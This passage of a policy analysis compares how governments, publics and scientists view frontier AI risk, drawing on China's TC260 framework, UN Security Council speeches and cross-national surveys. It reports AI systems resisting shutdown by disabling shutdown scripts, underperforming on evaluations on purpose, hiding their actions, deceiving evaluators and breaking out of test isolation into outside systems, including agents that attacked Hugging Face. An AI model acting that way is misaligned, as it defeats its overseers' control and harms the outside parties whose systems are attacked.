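China's most detailed official account of frontier risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The government issued it on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports. Earlier versions came out in 2024 and 2025.

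TC260 sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks come from using AI, for example in robots or cyberattacks. Secondary risks are the wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. The committee proposes technical countermeasures for each group, then general governance measures and separate advice for developers, deployers, operators and users. An appendix deals only with agents.

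On loss of control, TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed what humans can foresee and control. Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as one of his two reasons for slowing down. In the chapter on inherent risks, TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

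The third passage is a box of examples taken from industry reports. Some models told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. In some cases, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems. That description closely fits the July attack on Hugging Face, though the box names no company. Because TC260 is relaying reports by others, the box is evidence of what Chinese officials consider credible, but not independent evidence of how models behave.

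The framework also contains material that Western safety researchers would be unlikely to include. Under supply-chain security, TC260 lists "individual countries" that use technological monopoly and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. It places this among the inherent risks of AI, in the same chapter as models that deceive their evaluators. It also treats the output of illegal information as a safety failure, and in China illegal information includes a good deal of political speech. TC260 calls promoting innovation and development the first priority, and Kratsios could easily accept that ranking.

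The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described version 2.0 as non-binding but useful as a sign of how China's AI policy community was thinking, and suggested that it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Later developments give that suggestion some support. In May 2026 China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and it reserves final decisions for the user. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

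China's established binding rules focus on AI services offered to the public and the content they produce. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to public services in mainland China, but not to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. Providers must obtain their training data lawfully and keep prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the state, out of what their models produce. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Separate rules require labels on AI-generated content.

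This leaves a gap during testing, which is when the 2026 incidents happened. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested and were not serving customers. If a Chinese company had run the same test, the generative AI measures would probably not have applied, although ordinary laws against hacking would have. The new AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. For now, China addresses loss of control most strongly in guidance, while its strongest legal duties concern what chatbots may tell the public.

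It is also unclear how high loss of control ranks among Chinese priorities. The same newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted loss of control as a risk of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but did not address AI's role in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyber misuse. Both documents came before the Hugging Face attack, and the tone has become more urgent since. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems.

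Chinese officials also worry about American models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India. Amodei similarly distrusts Chinese projects. When each side distrusts the other, a greater danger from AI can give both a reason to race.

Outlook India quotes Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. He seems to be right that they name largely the same dangers. But a government that counts export controls among the dangers is also saying who is causing the danger, and Washington will not accept that.

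### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France chaired the Council that month and called a high-level meeting on AI and international security. The governments replied after hearing about the risks from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The American and Chinese replies differed widely. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge "through monopoly in their quest for digital hegemony". He objected to countries forming cliques and making others choose sides, which he said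 would split technical standards and seriously endanger global security. He wanted more open-source AI and cooperation, and invited other states to join China's initiative on AI governance.

Fu also named dangers. He wanted technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight, and to counter misinformation and hate speech. He also asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, which overlaps with the incident channel Washington was discussing that week. But most of his statement, at least as news agencies report it, concerns who controls the technology and who gets to use it. Kratsios likewise spent much of his time on who should govern. Neither spent long on how a frontier model might escape its operators, although the company whose platform OpenAI's agents had broken into also addressed the meeting.

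The same quarrel had arisen at the Council's meeting in September 2025, when the Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu argued that the Council was duty-bound to assist in global AI governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Kratsios rejected the idea. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes an earlier statement of China's official position, the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, and it was looking for encouraging statements. Its collection is good evidence that Beijing has repeated the offer for years, but it does not show which limits Beijing would accept on its own companies.

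A day after the Council met, Xi Jinping said at the White House that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). His words were much milder than Fu's. He was addressing the one government whose chips China wants, while Fu's audience in New York was developing countries whose support it seeks.

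### Europe, Britain, India and Russia

The European Union has the most demanding binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention weapons development, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and problems in keeping a model aligned with human intent. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always consider.

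The Act excludes military and national security uses. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it shares some of the weakness of the Chinese measures. In the Security Council, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued that the ability to understand and control AI must keep pace with its capabilities, and he wanted common rules within the UN.

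Britain warns about AI risk as strongly as the EU does, but has much less law to address it. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply principles that had no statutory force. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which shifted its focus towards misuse and other serious harm. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Council in 2026 that company leaders were right to say preventing a disaster could not be left to them. The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) reports that he wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards.

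A year earlier, his colleague David Lammy had spoken to the Council mainly about war. He warned of miscalculation, unintended escalation and chatbots stirring up conflict, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. The same party was in power both times, and Britain's place in the industry had hardly changed. The attacks of summer 2026 are the obvious reason for the shift, though different speakers and briefs may account for some of it.

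India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. They state that a separate AI law was not needed at that stage and include "innovation over restraint" among their principles. Their main examples of harm include deepfakes and discrimination. At a Security Council debate on technology and conflict, ambassador Harish Parvathaneni said that human judgement and oversight remain essential in weapons systems and warned of terrorists misusing AI. He also said that any use of AI in conflicts should respect sovereignty, as The Asian Age's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* reports. Because the debate was about war, the speech is weak evidence of India's views on civilian use of frontier models.

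Russia's AI strategy, a 2019 presidential decree revised in 2024, is mainly a plan for developing the technology. The revised text lists foreign restrictions on access among the country's difficulties. In the Council's September debate, deputy ambassador Alexander Lepkin said that reducing AI's risks means above all keeping humans in control of what AI does. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, add that he wanted each state to decide on such controls for itself. On this point he was much closer to Kratsios than to Fu. He also wanted international dialogue to be between governments, inclusive and based on consensus.

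### States that mainly use AI

Attention to AI has spread well beyond the countries that build it. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, said 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five in 2022. He said many of them asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, then a member of the Security Council, warned against dependence, saying that developing countries must not be mere users of technologies designed elsewhere or recipients of standards they had little part in shaping. In 2025 Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, had called this dependence "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister had said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations.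 African governments also talk about loss of human control, but often in connection with weapons. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, for instance, wanted the Council to make sure that armies do not use AI without human oversight.

The United Arab Emirates has money, data centres and very high use of AI, and its official texts describe AI in yet another way. Its 2024 charter for developing and using AI lists 12 non-binding principles, including safety, privacy, fairness and human oversight. The principles apply to AI in general and barely cover the risks specific to frontier models. The charter presents AI largely as an opportunity in which the country intends to lead, and expresses little of the Congolese minister's fear of being left out.

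| Government | Main text or speech | Legal force | Dangers it stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan (2025); UN speeches (2025, 2026) | Instructs agencies; no duties on developers | Misuse, losing the lead, global regulation |
| China | Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Loss of control, cyberattacks, export controls |
| China | Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding for public services | Illegal content, unlawful training data |
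| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Binding, with fines | Misuse, loss of control, harm to rights |
| United Kingdom | White paper (2023); UN speech (2026) | None | Disaster that companies cannot prevent alone |
| India | Governance guidelines (2025) | Voluntary | Deepfakes, discrimination, terrorist misuse |
| Russia | National strategy (2019, revised 2024); UN speech (2026) | Decree directing the state | Loss of human control, foreign restrictions |
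| United Arab Emirates | AI charter (2024) | None | Bias, loss of privacy, unsafe systems |
| DR Congo | UN speech (2026) | None | Dependence, exclusion from rule-making |

The results of a UN consultation are consistent with the speeches. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the first global dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Most UN members use AI but do not build it, so a ranking that counts governments equally will largely reflect the priorities of countries that only use it.

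The ranking has limits as evidence. People and organisations chose whether to write, and those most worried about safety were probably more likely to do so. A government that puts capacity-building first may also be quite concerned about safety, but doubt that it can do anything about a frontier model without computing power, trained staff or a regulator of its own. For negotiators, the useful finding is that many governments want help with capacity-building in return for taking part, and may sign safety rules more readily if they get it.

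### Political system or position in the AI economy

A common explanation for these differences is that democracies and authoritarian states fear different things and trust different institutions to deal with them. Another is that states' positions follow their economic interests. The country leading in AI does not want to be slowed down, its challenger wants the leader's advantages shared, and other countries want access to the technology. The United States and China differ in both political system and economic position, so we cannot tell which explanation is better by comparing those two countries.

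A government's political system is a poor guide to whether it wants common rules on AI. The United States, Britain and France are all democracies, but in September 2026 they took nearly opposite positions on global rules. Russia and China are both authoritarian, but China calls for a global governance framework while Russia wants controls to stay with each state. The United States and Russia have very different systems, yet both want regulation to remain national.

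It is a better guide to what else a government counts as a risk. Chinese rules treat politically forbidden speech as a safety matter, whereas the EU emphasizes individual rights. It may also affect whom a government trusts to carry out checks. Outlook India notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has, and relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. That difference could hinder a later agreement on common tests, because states would have to agree on who may carry them out.

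A country's position in the AI economy explains more of what its government asks for. The United States, which leads in AI, rejects outside constraints and offers its allies a share in the benefits. China, behind on models and short of chips, denounces monopoly and promotes open models, which its own companies publish. Congo wants a say in the rules. Russia fits this pattern less well. It is far behind at the frontier, so one might expect it to favour international limits on the leaders, but it seems to value freedom from outside control more.

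Neither explanation accounts for the change in American policy. The United States was also a democracy and the leader in AI in 2023 and 2024, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI and had its secretary of state chair a Security Council meeting on the subject. Its policy changed with the president, so a position that looks like a fixed national interest can reverse at an election, and a treaty partner has to allow for that. The economic explanation is the better of the two, but it rests on a comparison of only eight governments and the EU, several of them represented by a single speech.

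If this account is broadly right, convincing governments that frontier AI is dangerous will achieve less than its advocates hope. Fu Cong and TC260 already agree that much of the danger is real. They object to an arrangement in which China stays behind, and more evidence about deceptive models would not resolve that objection.

### Reading statements made for an audience

Governments also write to impress, bargain and delay, and a text alone rarely shows which purpose it serves. TC260's entry on export controls could reflect a sincere worry about supply, since suddenly losing software or chips can make systems less safe. It also lets Chinese diplomats present American trade policy as a threat to AI safety. Trump's boast that the United States leads China "by a lot" may be his honest estimate, or he may mean it to discourage a rival and please voters.

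Demands about procedure are especially ambiguous. Lepkin called for dialogue based on consensus, which lets any one state block a decision, so a government that wanted no rules at all could make the same request as one that wanted to cooperate. China's preference for the UN is also ambiguous, because working there gives developing countries a voice and moves the discussion to a forum where the United States has fewer allies. To tell what either government wants, one would need to see how it responded to a specific proposal.

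China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI trails the United States on a basic safety issue. It wants observers to check Beijing's regulations and promises against what they can see. That test is fair, and it applies equally to Washington's assurance that it keeps the frontier "moving safely and responsibly".

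Some official statements deserve more trust because they are inconvenient for the government that makes them. In Framework 3.0, the Chinese standards body TC260 concedes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy after release. Nine days later, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged the Security Council to promote open-source AI. TC260 had no obvious diplomatic reason to write down the main weakness of the models China is promoting abroad, so the passage probably reflects real concern among its drafters.

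## What publics and AI researchers in different countries say

Official texts show how governments want others to see AI risk. Surveys of the public are a partial check on these texts, because most respondents have no negotiating position to protect. They might also show whether a government that accepted common rules would meet resistance at home. Surveys of AI researchers can help show whether people who know the technology well disagree along national lines.

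Pollsters can ask people three separate questions about AI: whether it does more good than harm, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and whether states should agree on limits. Someone can expect great benefits and still think a small chance of catastrophe justifies a treaty. Pollsters have asked the first question in more than 100 countries. They ask the other two far less often, although the answers would matter more for frontier AI.

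### Whether AI does more good than harm

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026, and ran two further surveys in the United States. It did not survey China. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that in the median high-income country, 40% were mainly concerned and 14% mainly excited. In the median middle-income country, the figures were 31% and 13%.

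Individual countries differ widely from the medians. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in the previous year's survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

Gallup, another American pollster, published much more positive results in the same month as Pew's 2026 results. Optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the 37, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). By coincidence, Pew also surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and in 34 of them people tended to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect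 AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

The two lists of countries differ, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. When interviewers asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose. One Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore used separate yes-or-no questions in its 2026 World Poll about whether people felt happy, sad, worried and so on. The September results probably come from that questionnaire. If so, a person who felt both happy and worried could say yes to both, whereas Pew would have put that person in the middle.

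*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of Americans' views of AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. In Pew's survey, 52% were mainly concerned, 9% were mainly excited and 37% took the middle option.

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, reaches more countries. In 2021 it asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said help and 28% said harm, according to the foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, so about a third chose neither. The foundation's *Will AI help or harm us?* (2023) ranks countries by the ratio of help to harm answers, which leaves out that third.

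The poll's latest wave covered 143,459 people in 140 countries in 2025. AI was a topic in earlier waves, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) does not list it among the main research priorities for this one, so the 2021 answers may still be the newest from this source. Gallup interviewed people face to face in 93 countries and by telephone in 46. China was the only country where it used a web survey, which drew more than 3,000 people from commercial panels that members join voluntarily. Quotas made the sample resemble the population in age, gender, region and education, but they could not correct for other differences between people who join online panels and people who don't, probably including ease with technology.

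In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the French polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. But Ipsos interviews people online, and it warns that its samples in China, India, Indonesia and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed in 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks had risen since 2022.

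The accounting network KPMG and the University of Melbourne studied a slightly different question, whether people trust AI. They surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China and the United States, between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) measured how willing people were to rely on AI systems and share information with them. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

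| Survey | Fieldwork | Coverage | What it measured | Spread | People in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February–June 2026 | 37 countries; 42,151 adults outside the US | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | Mainly concerned: median 40% in high-income countries, 31% in middle-income | Not surveyed |
| Poushter and colleagues (Pew) | January–June 2025 | 25 countries; 28,333 adults outside the US | The same | Mainly concerned: 50% in the US and Italy, 16% in South Korea | Not surveyed |
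| Ipsos | April–May 2024 | 32 countries; almost 24,000 adults | More benefits than drawbacks | Agree: 83% in China, 36% in the Netherlands | Online; more urban and affluent than the population |
| Gillespie and colleagues (KPMG–Melbourne) | November 2024–January 2025 | 47 countries; over 48,000 people | Willingness to trust AI | 57% in emerging economies, 39% in advanced | Online panel |
| World Risk Poll | 2021 | 121 countries; 125,000 people | AI will mostly help or mostly harm | Worldwide: 39% help, 28% harm | Voluntary web panel in the 2023 and 2025 waves |

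None of these surveys is really about frontier AI. In Gallup's trial interviews, people generally took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup now defines AI by naming familiar tools and uses, such as writing text and making images. This definition suits a poll of the general public, but answers given with a writing assistant in mind tell us very little about how people view agents that break into other companies' computers. Pew also finished its interviews before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026.

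### Whether it could cause catastrophe, and whether states should agree on limits

No major cross-national survey appears to have asked Americans and Chinese, in the same words, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is or whether their governments should agree to limit frontier development. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because much of the debate about coordination assumes that somebody knows how the two publics compare.

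The KPMG–Melbourne study comes closest to measuring public support for rules. Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, which republishes the announcement, claims "a public mandate for national and international AI regulation" and reports that only 43% of people believe current rules are adequate. That is weak evidence of a mandate to limit frontier models, because people who find today's rules inadequate may want better protection of their data, or labels on fake videos. A useful survey question for negotiators would be whether people would accept a slowdown at home if the rival country slowed down too, and whether they would still accept it if the rival might cheat.

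Polls relevant to catastrophic AI risk have mostly asked how important people consider the issue. The British research company Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Some may have been thinking of extinction and others of their jobs. Some people outside rich countries do fear catastrophe, though the example here is a single interview and can't show how common the fear is. A South African in Gallup's trial interviews was proud of ChatGPT, calling it his company's 15th employee, but also feared that "this thing is gonna kill us" because it knows our weaknesses.

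Pollsters have asked Americans about limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute reported in autumn 2025 that 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or never to build it. The institute campaigns for such limits and chose the wording, so the figure probably overstates support. The question was also about what developers should do, and a treaty with China might be less popular.

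Pew has also asked people which governments they trust to regulate AI effectively. In 2025, a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. In 2026, the figures were 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, but Pew had surveyed a different set of 12 mostly middle-income countries, among them Pakistan, Ghana and Peru (Pew Research Center, *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). Because the countries differed, the results do not show that anyone changed their mind.

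The answers seem to reflect views of the countries more than views of AI. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Most people in the 2025 survey trusted their own country to regulate AI, which seems closer to the American preference for national rules than to the Chinese or French preference for common ones. But Pew did not offer the UN or a treaty as an option, so respondents could not say whether they preferred either.

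### Do authoritarian and fast-growing countries worry less?

In the Ipsos survey, 80% of people in Indonesia, a democracy, agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, almost as many as in China (83%). Commentators often cite China's figure as evidence that people worry less about AI in authoritarian or fast-growing countries, but Indonesia's figure suggests that such optimism is not limited to authoritarian countries. If the commentators were right, Western governments would be under pressure to regulate while Beijing was not, and coordination would be harder.

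Pew's 2025 survey is more direct evidence against the claim. Of the 25 publics surveyed, the least worried were in South Korea (16%) and India (19%). Both countries hold competitive elections, though some indices no longer rate India a full democracy. Indonesia, at 32%, was close to the overall median of 34%. Among democracies alone, the share of people who were worried ranged from 16% to 50%. Pew surveyed hardly any clearly authoritarian states, so these figures cannot show how people there feel, but they do show that concern can be low without an authoritarian government.

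Indonesia's two results also differ largely because of method. Ipsos surveyed a relatively urban, affluent group online and asked about products, and Indonesians appeared to be among the most enthusiastic people in the world. Pew interviewed people face to face across the country, asked about their feelings, and found them about average. China has only been surveyed the first way, and a nationally representative survey there might well show opinion closer to the average.

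Economic growth doesn't explain the differences any better. India's economy is growing fast, but South Korea is rich and growing slowly, as is Japan, where 28% were mainly concerned. Brazil is a middle-income democracy like India, but 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned.

Some attitudes to AI track national income closely. In 2026 a median of 55% in high-income countries expected AI to reduce jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36% in middle-income ones. Pew notes that general concern about AI follows income much less closely, and people can expect job losses without being mainly concerned. In South Korea 76% expected fewer jobs but only 18% were mainly concerned, according to Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*. The World Risk Poll shows the reverse pattern by income, since the foundation behind it summarised the 2021 results as optimism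 in technology hubs and distrust in low-income regions.

People in poorer countries seem calmer about AI partly because many have no opinion. In 2025, only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, and about a quarter didn't say whether they were concerned or excited about it. Among those who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 19% of all respondents. That is still low, so unfamiliarity explains some of the difference from the United States, but far from all of it. It doesn't explain South Korea's result, because nearly everyone there answered. Most South Koreans, 61%, were equally concerned and excited.

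It is reasonable to suspect that people in China censor themselves in surveys. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), using list experiments. In a list experiment, one group sees a list of harmless statements and a second group sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit individually to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the second group's average is higher by 0.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. More than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

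Chinese respondents probably have little reason to hide worries about AI, because opinions about AI are less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party, and Chinese officials now warn about loss of control too. Self-censorship is more likely to distort answers about trust in the state, because it is riskier to say that the government cannot regulate AI. But people can also report high trust without being afraid of the state. In the 2025 Pew survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks.

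National attitudes can also change quickly. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that the share of Swedish adults under 35 who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% a year later. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, the share rose from 40% to 55% in two years. Young people's concern also grew in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Today's gap between the worried and the relaxed countries could therefore change within a few years, so diplomats could be wrong to treat it as a lasting cultural difference.

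### What AI researchers think

Researchers have been surveyed about catastrophe directly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778, about 15%, replied. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

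Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. It should have been no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. In the earlier worked example, 10% was the point at which a state's best choice changed from always racing to matching its rival. The payoffs in that example were invented and shouldn't be a basis for policy, but researchers' estimates are too imprecise to show which of those situations the world is in.

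Regional comparisons are scarce, and the best-known one is about timing. In a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, also led by Grace, the median forecast among Asian respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 30 years. The North American median was 74 years. The survey grouped researchers by where they took their first degree, so an "Asian" respondent might have been working in California. It also predates the chatbots that changed many forecasts. Such comparisons offer little evidence on whether researchers in China and the United States now differ on the danger.

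### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Good comparative surveys are lacking, so advocates of coordination often point to joint statements. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on and sign a statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The participants called on AI developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

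In Beijing in March 2024, AI researchers from different countries agreed on five red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power and influence, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They also said no system should carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, or keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, signed the statement.

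At a later meeting in Venice in September 2024, the signatories proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness, a requirement that developers demonstrate safety, and independent research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines that others could verify.

Chinese and Western scientists both signed these texts, which go well beyond statements of concern, but applying them is harder than agreeing on them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked outside systems and hid what they had done, so they came close to at least one line and perhaps crossed two. Whether they did depends on how much damage counts as serious, and the signatories gave nobody the power to decide that. The line on self-improvement has a similar gap, because a company that deliberately uses AI to build its next model can say that people approved every step,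 even if no one understood most of those steps.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is broader and less demanding. It grew out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026 and sets out research priorities in four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and making society more resilient. On loss of control, it calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for clear red lines that can be put into practice. It lists defining those red lines as research still to be done, more than two years after the Beijing meeting.

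A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and the requirement that people be able to interrupt it. The contributors admit that some of the ten, especially those for many agents working together, rest on immature research. They describe the consensus as a scientific document, not a policy one.

Organisers chose the participants in both cases. The International Dialogues invite a small group of prominent scientists and governance experts, who sign as individuals. Singapore's steering committee had 14 members, five of them at institutions based wholly or partly in mainland China. All four people who convened the first International Dialogue also sat on that committee, so the two processes are not independent evidence of agreement.

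The choice of participants at a safety meeting can make agreement among researchers look much wider or narrower than it is. People who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to be invited, or to accept. Suppose only one researcher in ten in each country favoured international red lines, and organisers invited 20 people from that tenth. Their statement would be unanimous, and it would look the same if nine in ten researchers agreed with it.

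Singapore's list of contributors includes staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research academy, but no one from CAISI, the American testing body, or from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance took part, but some companies that would have to obey a limit have not endorsed even the research agenda.

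The Chinese signatures still provide some information that a survey could not. Professors at leading Chinese universities depend on the state for their jobs and much of their funding. Several have publicly signed texts calling for international limits on AI, including one signed in Beijing, and have kept their standing. This suggests that the Chinese government at least tolerates the view, though it gives up very little by tolerating a professor's signature.

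### How little opinion binds a government

In the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, official policy is nearly the opposite of what public opinion would suggest. Americans are among the most worried people in Pew's surveys, but their government rejects global rules more firmly than almost any other. People in China appear unusually positive about AI in surveys with flawed samples, yet their government has published one of the most detailed official accounts of how AI might escape control. These two cases make it hard to argue that governments simply adopt their citizens' views, though they are too few to establish a general rule.

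Public opinion in a democracy influences policy mainly through the issues that decide votes, and in the Public First poll nearly two-thirds of people left AI out of their top concerns. Opinion can still sometimes block a policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after objections from governors, child-safety groups and others. In December President Trump signed an order telling federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate vote showed that politicians saw a risk in stopping all regulation, but it did not commit anyone to an agreement with China.

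Chinese leaders face no competitive national election, but they watch public opinion for signs of unrest. Experts may reach them more directly. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who signed the Beijing red lines and helped steer the Singapore Consensus, has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance. China's Framework 3.0 warns of models that deceive evaluators and acquire resources without permission, two of the behaviours the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out. The resemblance may reflect their influence, or officials and scientists may have read the same industry reports. By contrast, Bengio's briefing to the Security Council did not visibly change the American position.

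If publics push governments to act, they will probably push first on jobs, which worry people in most of the countries Pew surveyed. A government can respond to that without another country's consent, through training, benefits or taxes. It may even conclude that it should stay ahead in AI so that the remaining jobs are at home.

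## What the Bletchley Declaration commits states to

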